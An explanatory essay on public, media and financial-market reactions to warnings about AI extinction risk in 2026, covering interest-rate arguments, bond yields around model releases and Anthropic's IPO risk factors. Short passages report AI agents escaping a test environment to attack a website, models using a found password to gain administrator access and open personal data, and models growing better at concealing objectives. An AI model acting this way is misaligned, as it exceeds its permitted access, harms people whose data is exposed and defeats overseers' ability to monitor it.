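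Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety research company, gave another reason for the mockery. He said people had been discussing the idea for years, and AI workers had not woken up the previous week thinking that AI would kill everyone. On this account, some of them were laughing at the sudden fuss rather than the danger. Jain thinks there are concrete risks to prevent, including ways for hackers to bypass a model's safety restrictions.

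Marks's remark and the BBC's interviews don't show what most AI workers believe. Marks described colleagues at companies that may especially attract people who worry about AI, and the BBC quoted a handful of sceptics. An anonymous survey of employees would be better evidence.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, published a response to Coxon. According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus disagreed about the timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting. In a later post, Marcus was more dismissive of the risk of extinction but still warned of lesser catastrophes.

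A writer at Talking Points Memo doubts that anyone can put a number on the risk, and suggests considering a disaster that is easier to imagine, such as an AI system seizing control of the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who has worked at Google, went further in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*. She said that extinction does not keep her awake at night, and that people should discuss safety precisely and with evidence.

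### Why this warning spread

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that before Hubinger gave his figure, Hinton had given odds of 10–20% and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. It suggests that researchers and the public interpret such figures differently. People inside an AI company can use 10% to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the company's next generation of aircraft will end in disaster. If so, the number may have spread partly because people took it more literally than some researchers meant it.

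Earlier warnings provide a rough comparison. Lichtenberg (2026) lists several since 2023 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A dash in the table means he gives no figure.

| Warning | Who left, and from where | Probability of catastrophe | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Google | 10–20% | – |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | – | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | – | About 1 million in 48 hours |
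| July 2026, open letter | Nobody; over 1,100 AI workers signed | – | – |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Above 10%, from Hubinger | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's resignation fits the research on news values well. It gave journalists a date, a named person to interview and a conflict between an employee and two powerful companies, and Hubinger added a number short enough for a headline. But Hinton's departure also gave them a person, a date and a number, and he was far better known. Those features may have helped Coxon's warning spread, but they were evidently not enough by themselves.

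This time, people still employed at Anthropic confirmed what he had said. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, writes that former employees had made such claims before, and that he found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Current employees are harder to dismiss as people with a grudge, and their agreement gave newspapers a second story within hours.

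The public may also have been readier to listen. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face, which gave journalists a real incident to mention beside the hypothetical one. Many Americans were already angry about data centres. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Yet the July letter also appeared after the escape, when opposition to data centres was already strong, and did not have the same effect. It had no single author and was not accompanied by a resignation. The most plausible explanation is therefore that both the event and the public mood mattered, but the five warnings differ in too many ways to show how much each contributed.

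The post may also have spread by chance. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it themselves. Something trivial can start a cascade, such as the time of a post or which popular accounts happen to share it. If chance played a large part, an almost identical post a week later might have gone unnoticed. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

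View counts are also a poor measure of public attention. One account can view a post several times, so Lichtenberg is wrong to treat 100 million views as 100 million accounts. The totals cover different lengths of time, and views on X don't show how many articles newspapers printed or whether readers worried more afterwards.

A monthly count of articles from early 2023 to well after September 2026 would be a better test of the newsroom explanation. If journalists need an event to report, coverage of extinction should jump after each resignation or open letter and then fall back, even when experts' estimates of the risk have not changed. If journalists are following the danger itself, coverage should rise with those estimates, whether or not anyone resigns. These patterns could be hard to tell apart, because researchers may be more likely to resign when they think the danger is growing.

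## Market prices: what they can show about extinction risk

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, which gives them a financial reason to think carefully that people answering a poll about extinction don't have. A commentary in The Japan Times in October 2025 therefore suggested using market prices to find out what people with "skin in the game" believe about AI. But extinction is hard to bet on, and most prices would be much the same whether or not investors feared it.

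### A bet nobody can collect

If a bookmaker's ticket that pays £1,000 in the event of rain sells for £300, buyers probably put the chance of rain at about 30%. The price of a ticket that pays £1,000 if humanity dies out within ten years can't show how likely buyers think extinction is. Nobody would be left to collect the winnings, so the ticket is worth nothing even to a buyer who is certain of extinction.

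Comparing the prices of ordinary assets doesn't reveal extinction risk either. If there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead in ten years, any payment due then is worth a tenth less today, whether it comes from a bank or a farm. If the farm's payment was worth twice as much as the bank's before, it is still worth twice as much.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a formal version of this argument. In the theory of asset prices, the price of a future payment Y is the average, over all possible futures, of Y multiplied by M, which measures how much people value money in that future compared with money today. After extinction M is zero, so those futures add nothing to any price. When we divide the price of one payment by the price of another due on the same date, the chance of extinction cancels out:

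price of Y ÷ price of Y′ = E[MY | M > 0] ÷ E[MY′ | M > 0]

E stands for an average, and "M > 0" limits it to futures in which money still has value. A war that would destroy New York but spare Kansas should change the price of a New York company relative to a Kansas one, but a danger that would kill everyone should not affect their relative price.

A contract that pays out during a panic before extinction is different, because its owner has time to spend the money. One example is a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date, and so becomes valuable if share prices collapse. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and in a third of those cases investors see it coming and panic months ahead. A contract that pays £1,000 in a panic would then have about a 3.3% chance of paying out and be worth about £33. But someone who expects no extinction,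 and sees a 3.3% chance of a panic over a false alarm, would also pay about £33. The price can therefore show how likely investors think a panic is, but not whether they expect people to survive it.

### The interest-rate argument

Extinction would make future money worthless but wouldn't change the value of money today, so extinction risk should affect the price of future money relative to money now. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to argue that interest rates show whether investors expect AI either to transform the world or to end it. They looked at the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

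Suppose a government bond promises £1,000 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, and investors want a return of 2% a year. They will pay £820 for it. If they come to believe there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to receive the money, they will pay only 90% of that, or £738. At that price, the bond returns about 3.1% a year, so the government has to pay roughly one percentage point more to borrow.

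The general rule is approximately

r = ρ + h + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the hazard rate of extinction and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. The hazard rate is the probability per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. The last symbol, γ, measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues include the chance of death in impatience, but giving it a separate term makes its effect easier to see.

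If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of surviving ten years is e^(−10h). If the chance of extinction in that time is 10%, the chance of survival is 0.9, so h is −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05% a year. If investors generally believed the risk was this high, and nothing else changed, real interest rates should be about one percentage point higher.

Rapid growth would also raise interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Chow and colleagues give an example in which impatience is 1% and γ is 1. If expected growth rises from 2% a year to 30%, the real interest rate rises from 3% to 31%.

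| What investors come to believe | Effect on the real interest rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5% chance of extinction within a century | +0.05 |
| 10% chance of extinction within 50 years | +0.21 |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | +1.05 |
| Growth of 30% a year instead of 2% (γ = 1) | +28 |

A high interest rate therefore could not show whether investors were hopeful or afraid, but a low one would be evidence that they were neither. Rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in the autumn of 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. They concluded that either investors were right and transformative AI was probably decades away, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. They estimated the possible profit at $1 trillion in the market for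 US government bonds alone.

The argument is much stronger for growth than for extinction. Real rates never rose above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined, so other influences could hardly hide an effect of 28 points, though they could easily hide an effect of one point. The American 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% by December, more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would explain. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that ageing populations, longer retirements and slower population growth also affect rates, but reply that explosive growth would outweigh them all. That reply does not apply to an extinction risk of 1% a year. The 5% chance within a century that Coleman's American respondents typically gave would be too small to detect in interest rates even if every investor believed it.

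Fear of a catastrophe that leaves survivors can also push rates down, because people save to protect themselves. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption, but bonds still pay in full. With γ at 1, this lowers the real rate by about one percentage point, which cancels the effect of a 1% yearly chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it lowers the rate by three points. If investors feared both kinds of disaster, rates could therefore stay the same or even fall.

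### Do people who expect to die save less?

Chow and colleagues plotted real interest rates against later economic growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. They did no formal statistical tests, and warned that the periods overlap and that growth in the four countries moves together. But they found essentially no studies of how real interest rates respond to existential risk, partly because nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed.

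They relied instead on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than other carriers. A few papers also found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less, though Chow and colleagues consider this research severely limited for their purposes.

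The Malawi and Huntington's findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see. Extinction could have a stronger effect, because a dying person may still save for their children, while extinction would leave no heirs. But the studies show how people behave once they believe they will die early. It is less clear that people would believe a forecast of extinction, which is easier to dispute than a positive test for the Huntington's gene.

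### Few believers and a poor trade

The simplest objection to the interest-rate argument is that few investors hold the belief. Prices roughly reflect investors' views, weighted by wealth. If people with 5% of the wealth put the hazard at 1.05% a year and everyone else put it at zero, rates would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points. Rates would still be useful for studying what people believe, since a small rise would mean that rich investors seldom fear extinction or seldom act on the fear. The objection is a problem only for someone who takes low rates as evidence that the danger itself is small.

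That further step relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know, because anyone who knows better will trade until the price is right. But trades based on an expectation of extinction pay badly. An investor who expects higher interest rates can bet against long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. A one-point rise cuts the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about a quarter. The investor profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money, so someone who is right about extinction may gain nothing.

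Chow and colleagues suggest that people who think the market is wrong could also borrow cheaply and spend the money now. But few households can borrow as cheaply as a government. For someone who expects a 1% chance of extinction each year, paying two points more than the government for a loan would more than cancel the advantage of borrowing.

Economists also dispute the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new kinds of goods, for example, people may value extra money in the future nearly as much as they do now, and so have no reason to stop saving. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate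 falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more.

Chow and colleagues thought the effect of inequality was easy to exaggerate, partly because the people who became extremely rich would also have the most influence on prices. In Maresca's model, the result depends on who buys the bonds. Neither argument about inequality applies to extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike.

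### Bond yields when companies release new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates change when investors learn something new about AI. The latest version of their paper, dated July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how the yields on US government bonds (the returns buyers get at the current price) changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. They included bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because the yields on these bonds are close to the real interest rate.

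Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, when outside testers already had access to at least some of the models.

Many other things move bond prices, so the researchers also picked random dates within the same years, 5,000 times, and checked how often these produced an equally large change. They adjusted for the number of bonds tested and found that a change this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 days on either side of a release. In the 30-day window it would appear by chance about 13% of the time, so the longer-lasting fall is less certain.

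They also divided the releases according to forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17. Chance would produce a fall like that less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one.

The simple rule predicts the opposite. If faster progress made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Taken literally, the rule implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points.

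Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. For investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance to fall that much, it would have had to be at least 2.93% in late 2022, which is at least 26% over a decade. This is hard to believe, because investors were then lending to the American government for 30 years at a real rate below 2%.

Relative prices provide a further check. If extinction becomes more likely and nothing else changes, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay on the same date should lose value in the same proportion, so the ratio of their prices should stay the same. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio did change for bonds with a long time left to run. A change in the perceived chance of extinction could therefore have played a part, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

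They consider several other explanations. Maresca's mechanism would make yields fall on good news about AI. Yields would also fall if AI enriched people who already save a large share of their income, because total saving would rise. Good news might also make US government debt seem safer by raising expected tax revenue, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against that explanation.

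None of these explains why yields did not rise after the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have been disappointing in every way. Even around them, the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of half a percentage point.

The dates are also close together. More than half of the 30 fall in 2025, and a typical trading day in the study falls within about two of the 61-day windows, so it is hard to tell which release a change in yields is linked to. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the overlapping effects, and found that yields still fell around the encouraging releases when they left out any one, two or three dates, though for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields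 fell around the release of models that companies keep private but rose around models that anyone can download, so investors do not seem to treat all progress in AI alike.

The answer to the question in the paper's title has also changed. The 2025 version covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summarised its answer as "No". In 2026 Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors, taken together, take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy. Both readings start from a fall in yields. The blog post's answer is based on the direction of the change, because yields would be expected to rise if investors anticipated a boom or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi emphasise that yields moved at all. Their reading is reasonable for AI's effect on the economy, but it is not evidence that investors fear extinction.

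### Share prices during the Cuban missile crisis

No one has seen how markets behave just before human extinction, but in October 1962 investors had reason to think that a nuclear war might start within the week. On the evening of October 22, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba. Time reported that the Dow Jones index of American industrial shares fell the next day by the most in four months, while speculators pushed up the prices of gold, sugar, grain and copper.

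The fall did not last. The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) notes that American shares "flatlined" over the 13 days of the crisis, and describes this as remarkable given what could have happened. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) reports that American shares had lost more on single days that May and June, that Canadian shares fell further on 11 other days in the period studied, and that Mexican shares rose on the day after Kennedy's speech.

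Burdekin and Siklos argue that the averages hide a real reaction. They found that on the worst 1% of trading days, greater uncertainty went with larger losses in all three countries. But over six years, that is only about 15 days. They also estimated uncertainty indirectly, from how extreme recent share returns had been. Their result therefore shows that markets behaved unusually, but it is weak evidence of what investors feared.

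*No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer, 2021) found a clearer sign that investors were thinking about bombs. American shares fell by 2.63% on the first trading day after the speech. Companies with headquarters in the ten largest urban areas, which both the public and government planners thought were the most likely targets, fell by 0.73 percentage points more than companies elsewhere. The gap shrank as the crisis passed. Finer repeated the comparison on other days over several years and found few gaps as large.

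Relative prices could move this way because most people did not expect nuclear war to kill everyone. In a 1963 survey that Finer cites, a majority thought the United States could recover from a nuclear war. So an investor could sensibly prefer a company with headquarters in a small town to one with headquarters in Manhattan. If investors had expected no survivors anywhere, the location of the headquarters would not have mattered.

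Finer then asked whether the overall fall was large enough. From opinion polls and earlier crises, he estimated that investors would have put the chance of such a crisis ending in nuclear war at about 9%. If a war would have halved the value of shares, a 9% chance of one should have lowered prices by 4.5%, even before allowing for investors' dislike of risk. This is only a rough comparison, because share prices before the speech already reflected some danger of war. Finer's fuller model also predicted a larger fall than the actual one, unless investors minded risk less than economists usually suppose. If they did not, either they underreacted or the polls did not show what they believed.

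Selfish reasoning could also explain part of the calm. Burdekin and Siklos point out that betting on a fall in share prices may not pay if the cause is near-total destruction. An investor who sold everything on the 23rd would have gained little if war had broken out, and would have missed the recovery that came when it didn't. The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* calls ignoring such events a more sophisticated strategy than it first appears. Investors who bought shares during past nuclear scares did well only because the wars never started. Their profits, like the peaceful years under nuclear deterrence, are therefore weak evidence about the risk they took.

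### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has repeatedly asked people who fear that AI will kill everyone why they don't bet against the stock market. He suspects that those who aren't willing to risk money on this belief don't fully hold it.

A common reply, given by the journalist Tom Chivers, is that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so betting against it would probably lose money, and in the unlikely case that AI kills everyone, winning the bet would be pointless. Others add that they have no idea when the disaster will come, and someone who bets against shares ten years too early may lose a fortune before being proved right.

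Cowen answered in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He accepts that a worried person could keep most of their money in shares, but says they should also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if share prices fall a long way. He argues that many of the bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm well before everyone dies, when the owner could cash in the options. If the alarm never comes, the worried person has bought insurance they didn't need. He thinks people who don't buy the options may not, deep down, expect things to go so badly.

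The options are a worse bet than Cowen suggests. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% over ten years and thinks a visible panic would come first in half of those cases. The options then have roughly a 0.5% chance of paying out because of AI in any one year. Ignoring crashes with other causes, someone who spends $5,000 a year would need a payout of about $1 million to break even. They would then have only the months between the panic and extinction to spend it, whereas a homeowner with fire insurance lives on after the fire and needs a new house.

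Put options make more sense for someone who fears an AI disaster that most people survive, since money would still be useful afterwards. Many people who worry about extinction also worry about lesser catastrophes, and Cowen can fairly ask why so few of them insure against those. They may have doubts about the risk, or they may just dislike trading options. Many people who fear an ordinary stock market crash don't buy put options either.

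We also shouldn't expect a belief in extinction risk to change a person's finances much. Under the interest-rate rule, someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should treat their savings as if they earned about one percentage point less a year. They might put less into a pension or take a holiday sooner, but the difference would probably be hard to notice in their bank statements. Giving up a well-paid job, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, is a stronger sign of sincerity than failing to buy a put option is of insincerity, though it is no better as evidence that the belief is true.

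### High share prices as a sign of fear

The most visible market reaction to AI has been a rise in the value of companies that make chips or build AI systems. People usually take this as optimism. Chow and colleagues note that the rise could reflect only hopes for AI that does what people want, because shares in a chipmaker would be worthless to investors if AI killed them.

Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), an AI-generated paper that Andrews and Farboodi cite, offers a gloomier interpretation. In its model, investors fear that a sudden leap in AI will reduce their income and consumption. Most cannot invest in the private companies that would gain the most, so they buy publicly traded AI shares as the next best protection and bid up the price. A translator who fears that AI will take her work might buy shares in an AI company as protection, even if she hopes its products fail.

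The model shows that high share prices can be compatible with fear, but it does not measure how much of actual prices comes from fear. It also assumes that the translator survives to spend her dividends. The paper is about people losing their livelihoods, and AI shares offer no protection against extinction.

### The missing market for survival

Every investor could believe in the danger, and prices could fully reflect it, without anyone paying to prevent it. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture given in May, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh describes a "missing market for survival".

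To estimate the value of preventing deaths, economists look at how much people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. Suppose someone would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. At the same rate, they would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. If a $500 million safety project reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would be worth $1 billion to a country of 100 million such people, twice its cost. But no individual would pay more than $10 towards it, and everyone would benefit whether or not they had paid. Each person does best if the others pay, so the project may never happen.

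Countries face the same problem, since any country that reduces the risk of extinction reduces it for all the others. Future generations have even more at stake, but they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. Leigh adds that companies earn money by making AI more powerful, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to rivals and the public. Politicians also have a reason to hold back from prevention, because voters see them respond to a crisis but rarely notice when a disaster has been prevented.

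Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones of how much is worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of national income each year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In his main version, where people care only about themselves, the figure is above 8%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, but they warn that their results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. All these calculations also depend on how likely extinction is and how much the spending would reduce that likelihood, neither of which can be worked out from market prices.

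Leigh's account can hold even if nobody is numb or biased. Each of the 100 million people could understand the danger perfectly, feel appropriately frightened and still keep the $10. The account explains the polls less well, because people can tell an interviewer that extinction is an important issue without spending money or waiting for others to do so first.

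## Investors, company filings and the financial press

Investors gain little by paying to prevent extinction, but they could still ask about the risk. The subject does sometimes appear in financial news. In March 2022 an investment research firm advised clients on what to do with their shares if civilisation might end within a year, and in October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that advanced AI could threaten humanity.

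To show how rare the subject was before 2026, someone would have to count how often business pages, annual reports and earnings calls (in which executives answer analysts' questions) mentioned extinction, because a few memorable cases aren't enough. The counts by Allaham and colleagues cover news sites in general, so they don't answer this question. A simple word search would mislead, since executives often say "existential risk" when they mean a rival or a lawsuit that could put the company out of business.

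### Two earlier warnings

In BCA Research's *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*, published soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the firm's chief global strategist, Peter Berezin, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next 12 months at 10%. That is about ten times the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's figure for AI. In the same note, BCA still advised investors to "largely ignore existential risk" and stay positive about shares, according to *Why investors should stop worrying (and learn to love the bomb)*. Business Insider's *A financial-research firm says there is a 10% chance of nuclear apocalypse* (2022) put the forecast and the advice in the same headline.

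Some outlets took Berezin to mean that shares would rise in a nuclear war. He denies meaning this in eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022). According to a column in the Daily Maverick, he reasoned that share prices would fall in a nuclear war, perhaps to zero, but so would the price of everything else. Since no investment would offer protection, he concluded that investors should own whatever will do well if there is no war.

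Suppose shares will return 10% over the year and cash 2% if peace holds, and a nuclear war would make both worthless. Shares are then the better choice whether the chance of war is 1% or 50%. But CFA Institute's *Nuclear Conflict* (2022) argues that a limited exchange could kill millions without ending life on Earth, and that the survivors would still care about their jobs and savings. If a limited war would halve the value of shares and leave cash untouched, a 5% chance of one would reduce the average return on shares to 7%. A 15% chance would reduce it to 1%, and cash would be the better choice.

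The economist Buiter (2022) agreed that nobody can insure a portfolio against the apocalypse, but rejected the idea that investors should therefore ignore the risk. He suggested that share prices might be in an "apocalypse-denial bubble". Berezin was not in denial, since he published a very high probability, 10%, and then explained why it should not affect his clients' choices. That figure may have been as imprecise as many of the numbers people give pollsters, but his advice did not depend on the danger being small.

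OpenAI advised its early investors to regard their money as a donation, partly because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work. Money could lose its importance because machines make everything cheap or because humanity is extinct. OpenAI thus warned investors that they might never enjoy a return, but did not say which of these outcomes to expect.

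### What analysts said in September 2026

Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* appeared on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Axios asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He said no, and that the question of whether a company might end civilisation doesn't come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were focusing on revenue because AI companies had grown so fast.

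Axios also explains how the danger could be good for business. If AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, even if they once had a choice. This argument makes more sense for hacking than for extinction. A bank that fears attacks by AI agents may well pay for an AI system that finds weaknesses in its software first. But if developers can't control their most powerful systems, buying more of them may not protect anyone.

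Other investors did see a threat to their money, though not from extinction itself. Paul Kedrosky, an investor who described opinion as "all over the map", said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in AI companies, which would dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. He compared such failures to CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which wiped out a good part of the company's market value.

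A journalist chose these four people to quote, and their views may not be typical. Sarma was also describing what investors ask, which may differ from what they believe. An investor who privately put the risk at 10% could still ask only about revenue.

On the same day, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed imaginary risk factors that lawyers might write for an AI company's share prospectus. The first offers no guarantee that the products won't cause civilisation to collapse, and describes this as acceptable for the sake of a noble mission. Another invites investors to work out the company's terminal value, then breaks off to avoid putting the word "terminal" in anyone's head. In finance, terminal value is the value of all the profits after the years that an analyst forecasts in detail. It usually accounts for much of a fast-growing company's value, and extinction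 would wipe out those later profits.

An Economist article, republished by Mint, treats the subject more seriously but also jokes about extinction. It describes a third group of investors, alongside those who expect AI to make a fortune and those who doubt it. This group thinks AI may be as capable as its supporters believe, and very dangerous. The article mentions hacking, fraud and bioweapons, then remarks that human extinction "would take the shine off any future listing". Jokes like these show that financial journalists had noticed the danger, but they also let a writer mention extinction without saying how likely it is.

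### The share moves of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind each said AI development needed to slow down. When markets reopened on Monday, an index of chipmakers' shares fell 5.9% in its worst day since July, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each rose more than 2%, and cybersecurity shares rose sharply.

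A slowdown explains most of this without reference to extinction. Chipmakers depend on new orders, which would fall if companies built fewer data centres. Microsoft and the other big buyers of chips would still have very profitable businesses and would need to spend less on equipment. Cybersecurity companies would benefit from fear of hacking. A slowdown would not be bad news for people worried about extinction either, since it would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

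Many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of the investment data company Reflexivity, expected competition with China to prevent one, and called any fall in AI shares a chance to buy. Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, thought the warnings would probably improve safety eventually, but did not believe that the leading developers would stop and write off the hundreds of billions they had invested. The market moves of 14 September therefore reflect guesses about future spending on AI, and can't be used to measure how many investors feared for their lives.

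### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must file a prospectus describing its business and finances. The prospectus lists risk factors, which are things that could harm the company or its investors. Shareholders may sue if the company leaves out a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of.

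A draft of Anthropic's prospectus reached some investors and reporters in September. Wang and Soni, writing for Reuters, found about 80 pages of risk factors in its 261-page main text, compared with 48 pages about the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had used only about 38 of 277 pages for its risk factors. SpaceX also builds rockets, so the businesses differ, but a company developing advanced AI can evidently write a much shorter risk section than Anthropic did.

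Anthropic published its filing on 26 October. By then the risk factors filled 93 of 335 pages, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 separate risks, the first of which is that Anthropic's models have acted in harmful ways that nobody requested and may do so again. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the length of this section with those in other technology companies' filings:

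| Company | Words in the risk factors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about four and a half times as long as Meta's. But it covers every kind of risk, including the loss of important customers and local opposition to data centres, so its length is a poor measure of how much space human extinction received. The risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is fairly close to Anthropic's in length. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a great many risks.

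The filing's wording is more unusual than its length. Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, turn them into weapons or allow them to act with little supervision. Wang and Soni thought that few if any public companies had ever suggested that their technology might cause human extinction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) goes a little further in its headline than the filing does, because "existential risk" is a broader term than "extinction".

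Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

Quotations in other reports support his point about grammar. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the filing describes the danger as a concern raised "both within our organization" and elsewhere. A company can report such a concern without endorsing it. The warning also gives no probability, so a reader who puts the chance at one in a million and a reader who puts it at one in four can both accept it. Yet Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put his own p(doom) at 10% to 25%.

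Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings, but that need not contradict Mowshowitz. A single sentence about existential risk is extraordinary by the standards of ordinary company filings, though it is mild compared with what Anthropic's own leaders and researchers have said publicly.

The filing is much more specific about smaller dangers that could lead to a large one. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. But it warns that models are getting better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they do what people want. Anthropic's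 models now write much of its code and help with its safety research, so a hidden fault could spread into later models.

### From human disaster to business risk

When a company warns investors of a disaster, the consequences for its business often matter more to them than the disaster itself. Anthropic warns that its models may improve faster than its safety measures. KSAT quotes the consequences as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", which could then hurt the business. Analysts outside the company also describe the risk in business terms. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research says the more immediate question is what misbehaving models mean for the company's ability to grow.

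| Danger | What it becomes for an investor | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Any company's AI causes a serious incident | Public backlash and strict rules for the whole industry | Anthropic, quoted by KSAT |
| An AI system causes a catastrophe | A liability that insurers may be unable to cover | Anthropic, quoted by CBS News |
| Models misbehave | Doubt about whether the company can grow | Noren |
| AI makes a costly mistake | A fall in the share price like CrowdStrike's | Malek |
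| AI alarms politicians | A government stake that dilutes other shareholders | Kedrosky |
| AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone | More demand for AI as a defence | Axios |

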